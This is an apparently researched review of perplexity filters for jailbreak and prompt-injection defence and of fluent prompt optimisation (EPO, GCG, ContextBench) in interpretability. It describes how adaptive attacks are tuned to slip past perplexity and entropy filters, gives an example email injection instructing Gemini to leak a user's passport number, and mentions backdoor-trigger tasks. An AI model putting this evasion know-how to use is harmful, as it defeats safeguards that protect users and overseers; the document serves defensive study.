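A perplexity filter relies on a single score, so it can separate attacks from ordinary prompts only if the two groups score differently under the reference model. If their scores follow the same distribution, any threshold flags the same share of each group. A filter that rejects 1% of ordinary prompts then catches 1% of attacks, which is no better than rejecting prompts at random, and catching half the attacks would require rejecting half the ordinary prompts. If attacks tend to score lower than ordinary prompts, the filter generally rejects a larger share of ordinary prompts than of attacks.

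Scoring the prompt in windows helps only when part of the attack has unusually high perplexity, as a gibberish suffix does but fluent attacks do not. In the 2023 adaptive test, GCG rarely produced a suffix that passed the filter and still worked as an attack.

### Two ways for an attack to be fluent

Some attack prompts are fluent because a person or a language model wrote them. Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak "semantic" if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and it contains no short stretch of tokens whose removal would make the attack fail. A role-play scenario meets both conditions because its harmful content is in its meaning, and every window of it is normal prose.

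In other attacks, a program searches for a suffix that has the desired effect on the chatbot, and keeps the text fluent by limiting or penalising high perplexity. Several such searches now produce prompts whose overall perplexity is within the benign range. The suffix is still separate from the request, though, and deleting it leaves a plain request that the chatbot would probably refuse. Feature visualisation produces optimised prompts in much the same way.

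Adversarial text can pass a fluency filter and still be far from readable, because the filter's limit may be loose. When Boreiko and colleagues required their random-search attack to pass their token-pair filter, the suffixes passed, and their median perplexity fell from 784,487 to 56,338, measured under Llama 2 7B in windows of eight tokens. Ordinary text still scores hundreds of times lower.

The distinction between written and searched text is not always clear. Some attacks have a language model draft many versions of a prompt and keep the one that works, and others train a model to write suffixes. Detection depends on whether the prompt has a point where ordinary text ends and text chosen for some other purpose begins.

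### A perplexity threshold on emails sent to Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports Google DeepMind's tests of a perplexity threshold against readable and unreadable attacks. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. In this test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scores only the email, because that is the part an attacker controls and including the rest of the conversation would dilute the score.

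The researchers used early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro and three kinds of attack. Beam Search adds tokens to the instruction purely for their effect, which leaves unreadable text. In Actor Critic and TAP, language models write and revise the instruction, so it stays readable. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of benign emails. These are the results for Pro:

| Attack | Text | Success rate of the best email, no defence | Emails the filter caught |
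|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 99.4% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 98.2% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 87.8% | 0% |

On Flash, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search emails and again none of the Actor Critic ones. Nobody had adapted the readable attacks to the filter. They were fluent because a language model wrote them, and their fluency barely reduced their effectiveness.

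Windows improved detection of the unreadable emails. With windows of 20 tokens, the best size tested, the filter caught 81% of Beam Search emails with no false alarms and 90.5% with a 1% false-alarm rate. The samples were probably small. A rate of 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, and 81% and 90.5% match 17 and 19 out of 21. If those were the real counts, the true detection rates could easily differ from the reported ones by 20 percentage points, but that is too little to explain the difference between the attacks.

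The false-alarm rate is less certain because the benign set consisted of 1,000 spam emails, and an assistant that reads a user's files will also read code, web addresses and mathematics. A threshold that flags 1% of emails could flag far more of a programmer's documents. The paper warns that such content may cause false alarms, and that one threshold and window size may not suit every topic, but it does not measure the false alarms.

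Other defences in the same test could detect the readable attacks. In one, which the paper calls self-reflection, the model checks whether its input contains a prompt injection. This caught every Actor Critic email on Pro and 65.1% on Flash, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 0% respectively. The readable emails therefore differed from benign ones in meaning, which perplexity does not measure. However, these attacks were not adapted to the defence.

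### An audit with jailbreaks from public sources

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues audited six defences that act on a chatbot's input, including a perplexity filter. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit communities and GitHub repositories, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at any results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and what they would expect to see if it were false. Perplexity filtering relies on attacks having higher perplexity than normal text. If they did not, the team expected almost no detections at any threshold.

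The filter was a variant called a token-ratio detector, with a sliding window of ten tokens and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

The figure of 3,000 overstates the evidence because it counts every combination of 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds. All six models received the same prompts, and a prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four, so the five thresholds amount to one test. The result is better read as no detections among 100 prompts, which is still a clear failure, though it is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3% for prompts like these.

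The audit also lists 803 records as filtered by the token-ratio heuristic, though none scored above the threshold, and does not explain how this fits with its total of zero detections. Jailbreaks succeeded in 11.5% of records with the filter and in 13.3% of conversations without it. On one model, Gemma 4, the success rate rose from 0% to 5% with the filter. The filter can't have caused that rise, because it only blocks prompts. Random variation between runs is a likelier explanation for both changes.

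Pratap and colleagues attribute this failure to the use of Alon and Kamfonas's detector as a general defence against jailbreaks, rather than to its design. Alon and Kamfonas built it to catch statistically unusual strings, which it still does, and acknowledged that it missed prompts written by people.

If a filter fails because of its design, a defender might try a better reference model, a different window or a more careful threshold. Those changes would not help much against a prompt that is ordinary prose. The audit recommends writing down what a defence assumes before relying on it, and looking for new defences that judge what a prompt is meant to achieve.

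Pratap and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the jailbreaks reverse the usual order, with perplexity at or below the benign range, so no threshold could catch them without discarding most benign traffic. This is plausible for long, well-written prompts. However, the audit gives no perplexity figures for benign prompts, so its data show only that the filter flagged none of the jailbreaks at the five thresholds.

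In this audit, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. None of the five defences tested on single prompts changed the average success rate by more than three percentage points.

### Counting token pairs instead of running a neural model

The choice of threshold and reference model does matter for attacks in which a search has kept the text probable. Research groups had measured fluency with different models and set different limits, which made their attacks hard to compare. In 2024, Boreiko and colleagues proposed a common threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do, and they published a revised version in 2025. Under this threat model, a prompt counts as a valid attack only if every window of eight tokens has a perplexity below a fixed limit.

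The perplexity comes from counts of adjacent tokens, called bigrams, in about a trillion tokens of public text. If C counts how often a token or pair occurs, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$p(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}\,w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

and the perplexity of a window of eight tokens is

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{p(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Adding one to every pair's count gives unseen pairs a small probability instead of zero.

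Boreiko and colleagues give four reasons for using counts instead of a neural network. The score doesn't depend on which chatbot is under attack, so results on different chatbots are comparable. Each pair's contribution is easy to inspect, because a high score means the pair is rare in the collection. A neural reference model may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, a problem that a table of counts avoids. The calculation is also just a lookup, so it needs no graphics processor.

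The limit is 38,276, chosen to let through 99.9% of windows of natural text. This means the negative log-probabilities of a window's seven pairs can total about 74 nats. A pair that never occurs in the collection adds about 21 nats if its first token occurs a billion times. A window can pass with three such pairs if its other four are common, but it can't pass with four such pairs. The filter therefore lets through isolated oddities, such as names and typing errors, but rejects runs of them.

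A bigram model scores each token using only the one before it, so a phrase such as "one of the same time as a lot" can score well even though it means nothing. Longer contexts made the filter worse because most sequences of five or six tokens never occur even in a very large collection, so normal text contains many unseen sequences too.

Boreiko and colleagues applied the limit to five attacks, using 300 harmful requests and ten chatbots with between one and 13 billion parameters. They measured each attack without the filter, then with the filter but no change to the attack, and finally with an attack that had to satisfy the filter as it ran. The average success rates were:

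| Attack | Constraint on the text before any filter | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | None | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | None | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | A language model rewrites the prompt | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | Tokens must be likely ones | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | A language model writes the prompt | 14% | 13% | 13% |

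Without adaptation, the filter seems to favour the attacks designed to be fluent, since it removes almost all the successes of random search and GCG. When every attack is adapted to the same perplexity limit, random search is again far ahead, and GCG is second. The fluent attacks had therefore sacrificed success for more fluency than the filter required. The filter reduces the success of random search, the strongest attack, by only seven percentage points once that attack is adapted, though a defender who looked only at the unadapted results would conclude that the filter had eliminated it.

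This ranking depends on the limit being so lenient, and it holds only for this set of chatbots, none of which is recent. PAIR did much better than its average on some of them, reaching 51% on Starling 7B.

Against Llama 2 7B, 53.4% of the pairs in the original random-search suffixes never occurred in the text collection, but after adaptation only 0.5% were unseen. Against the newer Llama 3.1 8B, only 3.6% were unseen even before adaptation. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained that model to resist gibberish, which would push an attack towards more natural pairs even without a filter.

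A suffix adapted to pass a filter based on one reference model may still fail a filter based on another. The adapted suffixes had a median perplexity of 56,338 under Llama 2, more than ten times the limit of 5,000 that the same researchers used for a windowed filter based on that model. A typical suffix would fail that filter, and the researchers had to run a separate search that took more computation to beat it. Combining filters might therefore increase the computation an attacker needs, though an attacker could search against both at once.

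The figure of 99.9% applies mainly to English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into other languages, the filter rejected the following shares:

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| English (original) | 0.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Korean | 0% |

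They describe these rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word forms, but a filter that rejects more than a quarter of plain German or Spanish sentences would be unusable in those languages. The near-zero rates for Chinese, Korean and Japanese don't necessarily mean that the filter works well there. It uses the Llama 2 tokeniser, which breaks many characters in these scripts into small pieces, and this probably lowers the score of any text in them, natural or not.

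### Looking for a change in entropy

If attacks and benign prompts have the same perplexity, a detector needs another signal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built such a test for their entropy detector, published in May 2026. They sorted attacks from three families designed to be fluent into 70 narrow perplexity bins on a logarithmic scale, then picked benign prompts to fill the bins in the same proportions. Half of the benign prompts came from a set of multilingual questions and half from a set of general instructions. The final test had 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts for each of six chatbots.

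The matching worked, as a randomly chosen attack had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen benign prompt between 46% and 51% of the time, depending on the chatbot. This measure is called AUROC, and at 50%, perplexity is no better than chance at identifying which prompt is the attack.

Entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, still rises when a fluent suffix begins, and it stays high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues offer an intuition for why a search for fluent text might cause this. Where the entropy is close to zero, only one continuation is probable, and choosing any other token makes the text much less fluent. Where the entropy is about 3 nats, as with 20 equally likely tokens, the attacker can choose any of the 20 and lower the text's log-probability by only about 3 nats. A search that needs a choice of tokens but must keep the text fluent will therefore tend to move into passages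 where the model is uncertain, whereas a person writing to express something has no particular reason to stay in such passages.

If H_t is a token's entropy, and μ and σ are the median entropy of the chatbot's standing instructions and the typical spread around it, the detector's running total W is

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

In the main tests k is 0, so entropy that stays 0.5σ above the baseline for 40 tokens adds 20 to the total, while a single 5σ spike adds only 5. Totals rose quickly on GCG suffixes and more slowly and variably on the fluent ones.

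Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared this detector with filters that score perplexity in windows, choosing the best window size for each chatbot. They used equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67, and filtering by whole-prompt perplexity did no better.

| Chatbot | Best windowed perplexity filter | Entropy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 |
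| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Windowed perplexity still works to some degree against fluent suffixes, even though whole-prompt perplexity is useless. The suffixes evidently contain short runs of improbable tokens that averaging over the whole prompt hides.

A detector with an F1 of 0.82 is not accurate enough to be a usable filter. On Llama 2 7B, 20.5% of the prompts it flagged were benign. These figures imply that it caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts, more than double the rate that Jain and colleagues called untenable. If 4% of real traffic were attacks, only about one in seven flagged prompts would be an attack. The benign prompts in this test were deliberately difficult, so the detector should flag a smaller share of benign prompts in ordinary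 traffic.

The improvement may come mainly from the running total rather than from entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried the running total on each token's negative log-probability. On Llama 2 7B this scored 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. Checking tokens one at a time scored 0.73 with log-probability and 0.70 with entropy. They kept entropy because the standing instructions provide a natural baseline for it.

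Length may account for some of this gain, because a running total can grow larger in a longer prompt and the benign prompts were matched to the attacks on perplexity, not on length. With k at 0, the total can also rise in a long benign prompt whose entropy only fluctuates around the baseline. Matching the prompts on both perplexity and length would show how much of the advantage comes from the suffix itself.

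The entropy detector's advantage also largely disappears on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold with one family of attacks left out, then tested on that family. The average F1 was 0.47 for the entropy detector and 0.48 for the best windowed filter. Both figures are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than benign prompts.

A more promising use is to decide which prompts to send to a guard model, since a false alarm then adds some computation instead of causing a refusal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with Llama Guard on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. The entropy detector cut calls to the guard by 42% with no loss in F1, compared with 18% for the best windowed filter. However, all the attacks in that test had suffixes. A jailbreak written by a person has no suffix to raise the entropy, so the detector might not send it to the guard,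 even when the guard would have caught it.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and a sample of benign prompts for setting the threshold. It covers only suffixes added to a user's prompt, so it would need further work to handle injections in emails or web pages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also warn that attackers may try to design suffixes that keep the change in entropy small. Their test included suffixes optimised to evade Llama Guard, but none to evade the entropy detector.

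## Evolutionary Prompt Optimization: perplexity as a term in feature visualisation

Attackers lower a prompt's perplexity to get past a filter. Interpretability researchers lower it to make the prompts they find readable, because a GCG search for a prompt that activates a neuron returns the same kind of gibberish as a GCG attack. In early 2024, Thompson and colleagues added cross-entropy to the search objective and ran the search with several weights on that term at once. They named the method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) and presented it as the first successful algorithm for fluent feature visualisation in language models.

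### The objective

For a prompt t, let f(t) be the activation of the chosen neuron or direction, and let H(t) be the prompt's cross-entropy under the reference model. EPO looks for the prompt that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,H(t)$$

The second term is the fluency penalty, and its weight λ sets how much the activation must rise to offset each added nat of cross-entropy. When λ is 2, a change that adds half a nat improves the score only if it raises the activation by more than 1. When λ is 0.1, that threshold drops to 0.05, so the search will accept almost any gibberish that raises the activation slightly.

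The target f can be any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the choice of tokens. Thompson and colleagues used the activations of single neurons, directions in the model's internal activations, and its score for a particular next word.

### How GCG picks a replacement

A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens allow about 600,000 single-token replacements. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to make a shortlist.

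*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how a gradient can exist when tokens are discrete. A language model first looks up each token's vector in a table. This gives the same result as multiplying the table by a list of 50,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so one backward pass through the model can estimate how the objective would change if a little of any vocabulary token were mixed in at any position.

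The gradient estimate can be badly wrong because a real replacement swaps the whole token. GCG therefore uses the gradients only to choose which replacements to try, then runs the model on each one and keeps the best.

Cardoso and colleagues tested how much the gradients help on 50 SAE latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They drew replacement tokens from GCG's shortlists and recorded which raised the activation. Tokens near the top of a shortlist were hardly more likely to raise it than tokens near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradients also undervalued punctuation and formatting tokens, some of which raised the activation. GCG seems to work because it tries many candidates and occasionally finds a very good one, even though its ranking is poor on average.

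### The steps of EPO

EPO keeps GCG's way of proposing replacements and changes what happens afterwards. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ in equal ratios from 0.1 to 10. These are roughly 0.1, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.4, 2.7, 5.2 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty, and shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
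3. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts to get their activations and cross-entropies.
5. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the new prompt with the highest score.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in total. Every 30 rounds, draw a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best under it, and continue from that one.

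For each λ, the method selects from all 256 new prompts. It can therefore fill the place for high activation with a prompt made by a replacement in a fluent one, and it can select the same prompt for several values of λ. Thompson and colleagues tried requiring eight different prompts, but this performed substantially worse.

Step 6 restarts the search because it often gets stuck. Results are much worse just after a restart, since only one prompt is left, but ten rounds later they are typically better at every level of fluency than they were before the restart.

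GCG is the special case of EPO with one prompt and λ fixed at 0. A full EPO run takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics card and tests 76,800 prompts, about 15% of the 513,000 model evaluations that Jain and colleagues allowed in their adaptive attack.

### Why EPO returns a frontier

A researcher can't easily choose λ in advance, because the right value depends on how strongly the feature can respond, how ordinary the text that activates it is, and how much gibberish the person reading the results will tolerate. EPO therefore lets the researcher choose afterwards from a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which it found no other prompt that was both more fluent and more activating.

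Thompson and colleagues first tried this on a target whose meaning was already known. They searched for prompts after which Pythia-12B would predict the word "dog". A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The target was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. If the difference is d, "dog" is e^d times as probable as the most probable other token. The search rejected any prompt that contained "dog", because otherwise it often just repeated the word.

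Two runs produced this frontier. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the values of λ for which each prompt scores best of the seven.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 | above 10.9 |
| The same, ending in "startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| The same, ending in "rile your" | 1.13 | 94 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
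| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
| The same, with "and" instead of "is" | 3.59 | 341 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| The same opening, with code symbols mixed in | 4.57 | 6,718 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| "canine reading", then fragments and symbols | 4.62 | 18,840 | below 0.05 |

After the first prompt, "dog" is only about a fifth as probable as the model's top prediction. Changing "a" to "your" makes "dog" the top prediction, because things that startle "your" something are often startling a pet. After the fourth prompt, "dog" is about 25 times as probable as the next most probable prediction, and after the last, about 100 times. The final step raises perplexity from 341 to 18,840 but adds only 1.03 to the logit difference. A search with λ fixed at 0.1 would have returned one of the two least readable prompts for a small gain, and one with λ fixed at 10 would have missed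 the word "canine".

Other targets have different frontiers. At a perplexity of no more than 130, the search reached a difference of 3.48 for the word "grand" and 2.85 for "AI", but only 1.13 for "dog". The variation was greater still among neurons. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers, with these results:

| Layer of the neuron | Highest activation below a perplexity of 100 | Highest activation at any perplexity | Share reached below 100 |
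|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 6% |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 73% |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 84% |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 48% |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 66% |

The layer 7 neuron reaches an activation of 1.98 at a perplexity of 112. A researcher who fixed the perplexity limit at 100 would miss this and would probably conclude that the neuron responds to nothing, though the same limit would reveal almost the full activation range of the layer 17 neuron.

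### What counts as ordinary text

Real 12-token slices of the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats, and two standard deviations above that is 5.9 nats. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat a prompt with a cross-entropy below about 6 nats, or a perplexity below about 403, as within the distribution of ordinary text. Five of the seven "dog" prompts fall below this threshold.

This limit is generous. If the scores of real slices followed a bell curve, only about 2% would be above 5.9 nats, so a prompt just under the limit would be about as improbable as the least probable few per cent of the Pile. The Pile also contains source code, tables and lists, so some of its slices don't look like sentences. The fifth "dog" prompt scores 5.8 and counts as ordinary, although few readers would call it English. A score below 6 shows that the reference model gives the prompt at least as high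 a probability as some real text of that length.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case in the paper is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times, each time from different random prompts. They found that activations above 5 almost always came from phrases used to introduce an example. These are some of the prompts, shortened to the relevant phrase:

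| Phrase in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "so for example" (with different text before it) | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 7.64 | 9.66 |

The neuron also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple". A researcher would need a very large collection of real text to find this misspelling, but a search that changes one token at a time can find it by chance.

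Some of the prompts combine phrases that people normally use separately, as in "ie for example". Thompson and colleagues say that a dataset search misses such combinations, and that the neuron responds more strongly to them than to either phrase alone. They infer that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. This would be useful to know because it suggests that separate mechanisms earlier in the model detect "i.e." and "example" and feed into the same neuron.

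The published prompts support this only weakly. "So for example" appears twice in the table, with activations of 7.34 and 10.13, so the words before the phrase can change the activation by almost 3. That is more than the difference between most of the combinations and the ordinary phrases, and neither of the two strongest prompts contains an unusual combination. A cleaner test would change only the phrase.

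The runs also varied widely. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and among prompts below 5 nats it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Many unrelated prompts can push this neuron to around 5, so a single run that ended at 2.4 would have given no reason to connect the neuron with examples. The results for the six neurons above came from one run each, and another run might give quite different results.

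### EPO against a search of real text

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running the model on a large body of text and listing the passages that activate the neuron most. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts for the "example" neuron with the 64 most activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The prompts covered the same range of activation and cross-entropy as the passages and extended well beyond it. At a cross-entropy of 4 nats, close to average for real text, EPO's prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the passages did.

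EPO achieved this with less text. Sixty runs test about 4.6 million prompts, or 55 million tokens, roughly a ninth of what the dataset search processed. However, one pass through a dataset can record the activations of every neuron in the model, while EPO has to be rerun for each neuron. EPO therefore takes less compute for a few neurons but more for thousands.

A higher activation doesn't always make a neuron easier to understand. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO again found prompts with higher activations than the dataset search, which reached at most 4.6. EPO's prompts contained words such as "nodal" and "modules", numbered list items, and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these have in common, and they consider the result only a small amount of evidence about what the neuron does.

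They also ran a broader test that didn't depend on interpreting anything. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream, which in Pythia-12B has 5,120 numbers per token. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions v at each of seven layers and looked for prompts whose residual stream x pointed as far as possible along them:

$$a = \left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{\!\top} v$$

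Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residual stream at that layer. Some directions are easier to reach than others, so they measured each result in standard deviations above the average for 1,024 random prompts. They compared EPO with the best of those prompts and with the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile.

With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest values. When Thompson and colleagues counted only EPO prompts below 6 nats, the dataset search did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. Much of EPO's advantage in this test therefore came from text outside the normal range. The limit may have disadvantaged EPO, because it seems to have been applied only to the finished results, after EPO had used part of its search on prompts that would not count. Restricting the search to prompts below 6 nats from the start might have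 closed the gap.

The dataset search also needed less computation. Running EPO once for each of the 350 directions would have processed over 300 million tokens, while a single scan of 100 million tokens served all the directions. Leaving out the computation for gradients, the scan needs less computation than EPO when there are more than about 110 targets.

Making prompts fluent did not reduce alignment very much in this test. When Thompson and colleagues accepted prompts up to three standard deviations below the best alignment, the most fluent ones had about the same distribution of cross-entropy as the Pile. But random directions are not features the model is known to use, so the test measures how far EPO can shift a model's activations and how fluent the prompts are, not whether they would help anyone understand a real feature.

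### Local minima and sensitivity to settings

The results vary widely between runs mostly because the search gets stuck. Thompson and colleagues describe one cause. EPO changes one token at a time, but many words consist of two. Suppose a better word needs two new tokens. After the first replacement, the prompt contains half of one word and half of another. If this makes two of the 12 tokens less probable by 8 nats each, cross-entropy rises by 1.3 nats. With λ at 2.7, EPO keeps the half-finished word only if it raises the activation by at least 3.6. The search will usually reject it and never reach the complete word, even when that word would improve both fluency and activation.

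*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness and proposes letting a language model rewrite several tokens together. Thompson and colleagues had suggested letting the search insert and delete tokens.

GCG has the same difficulty even without a fluency penalty. Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 SAE latents, most of them hard to activate. Runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest value in real text. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. The starting prompt and the replacements tried can each determine whether a search finds what a feature responds to, so a single weak result is little evidence about the feature.

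EPO also depends heavily on its settings. Thompson and colleagues warn that it fails to produce fluent prompts when the settings are poorly chosen, and say they did not search systematically for the best ones. In their work on attacks, they shortlisted 32 tokens per position instead of 512. In their experience, a short list makes the search settle faster, but on much less fluent prompts. They suspect that a list that grows during the run would work better than either fixed length.

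The range of λ also has to match the scale of the target's activation. Values from 0.1 to 10 suit a target whose activation is on about the same scale as cross-entropy, as it was for the neurons above. Cardoso and colleagues found that the highest activations of Gemma 2 2B's SAE latents are typically much larger in later layers. If a latent's activation can rise by 100, a λ of 10 hardly restrains the search, and even the most fluent prompts on the frontier may be gibberish.

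### From neurons to SAE latents

EPO finds the inputs that activate a neuron most, which may not be typical of what the neuron does. The "example" neuron responds to examples only when its activation is above 5, and EPO's prompts reveal little about the many other texts that activate it more weakly. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that feature visualisation can mislead in this way and that the search can miss whole groups of relevant prompts. Researchers who work with real text often look at passages that activate a neuron moderately as well as those that activate it most. EPO has no direct equivalent, though different runs tend to get stuck at different local optima, which provides some variety.

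The problem is worse if neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers now disagree about how common it is. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports an October 2026 estimate by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that nearly 90% of them have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. On this view, even the GoogLeNet neuron for cat faces and cars responds to one thing, a V-shaped contour that both share. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

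In 2024 the standard remedy was to study SAE latents, since each is supposed to correspond to one concept. Thompson and colleagues had left this for later work, and another group worked on it between May and October of that year. Graham and colleagues describe their 2025 experiments as the first use of such techniques on SAE latents, but the other group's work came earlier. *ADAPT* describes the prompts it produced as moderately interpretable.

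The group began with a GPT-2 Small latent that seemed to respond to text about legalising things. Its first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any passage in a sample of about three million tokens, which is a much easier test than the 500-million-token comparison used for the "example" neuron. The group then wrote its own version of EPO for the first Gemma 2B model, with 20-token prompts, values of λ from 1 to 20, and ten times as many candidates per run. Most of the prompts matched what the dataset passages with the strongest activations had suggested, including for latents that respond to repeated words or to officials refusing to give out information.

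The researchers had thought one latent responded to things being prohibited, but EPO's prompts for it were mostly about meetings, and they concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong. The prompts are not conclusive on their own, because EPO may have found an unusual way to activate the latent, but they were a reason to re-examine the interpretation.

The researchers also tried to activate two latents at once, the legalisation latent and one for Wonder Woman. They managed to activate both on the same token only by giving the fluency penalty a very low weight, and even then neither latent reached its highest activation. For comparison, they spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt by hand and came up with one about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis, but the two latents activated on different words.

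In these experiments, the fluency penalty also favoured text that people find odd. Gemma gave high probability to a few word fragments, such as "increa" and "secon", at the start of a text. Because the penalty favours probable tokens, prompts kept starting with these fragments. The group fixed this by placing Gemma's usual chat formatting before every prompt, which changed which tokens were probable at the start of the prompt.

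Later researchers have used the same kind of search for other purposes. For example, *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) applies it to residual-stream directions and SAE latents to find prompts that give a model a chosen persona.

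## ContextBench: a permitted range of cross-entropy, checked by human readers

EPO returns a frontier of prompts, from fluent to strongly activating, and the researcher chooses among them. Comparing methods requires a fixed rule for this choice, because one method's prompts may be stronger and another's more fluent. Graham and colleagues set one in ContextBench, a collection of 715 tasks whose current version they presented at ICLR 2026. They count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, and score each method on a task by the strongest effect among those prompts.

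ContextBench aims to find, before a model's release, the situations in which it misbehaves. It argues that fluent prompts are more likely than gibberish to occur in real use, and that they reveal more about how the model works.

In 205 of the tasks, the method has to activate an SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues picked these latents by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or to whole passages. They left out latents active on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%.

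Another 500 tasks use very short stories in which the method may rewrite one sentence. Each story stops just before a word, and the rewritten sentence has to make a target word more likely to come next than the natural word. In one story, Max goes hiking and reaches the summit "triumphant". EPO made "injured" more likely by writing that Max checks the weather but chooses unsuitable gear. The last ten tasks use models that behave abnormally when a planted trigger appears in the prompt.

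### Why the range has a lower limit

The fluency penalty in EPO always favours lower cross-entropy, but Graham and colleagues point out that very low values often mean a prompt repeats the same word. When Wang and colleagues repeated the endings of Wikipedia texts, average perplexity fell below 5. This corresponds to a cross-entropy below about 1.6 nats, well under the limit of 3.

The permitted cross-entropy range, 3 to 9, corresponds to perplexities from about 20 to about 8,100. Graham and colleagues chose it to match text written by people. In their data, all 67 sentences that people wrote for the story tasks fell within the range. This is evidence that the range includes human writing, but not that all text in the range reads like human writing.

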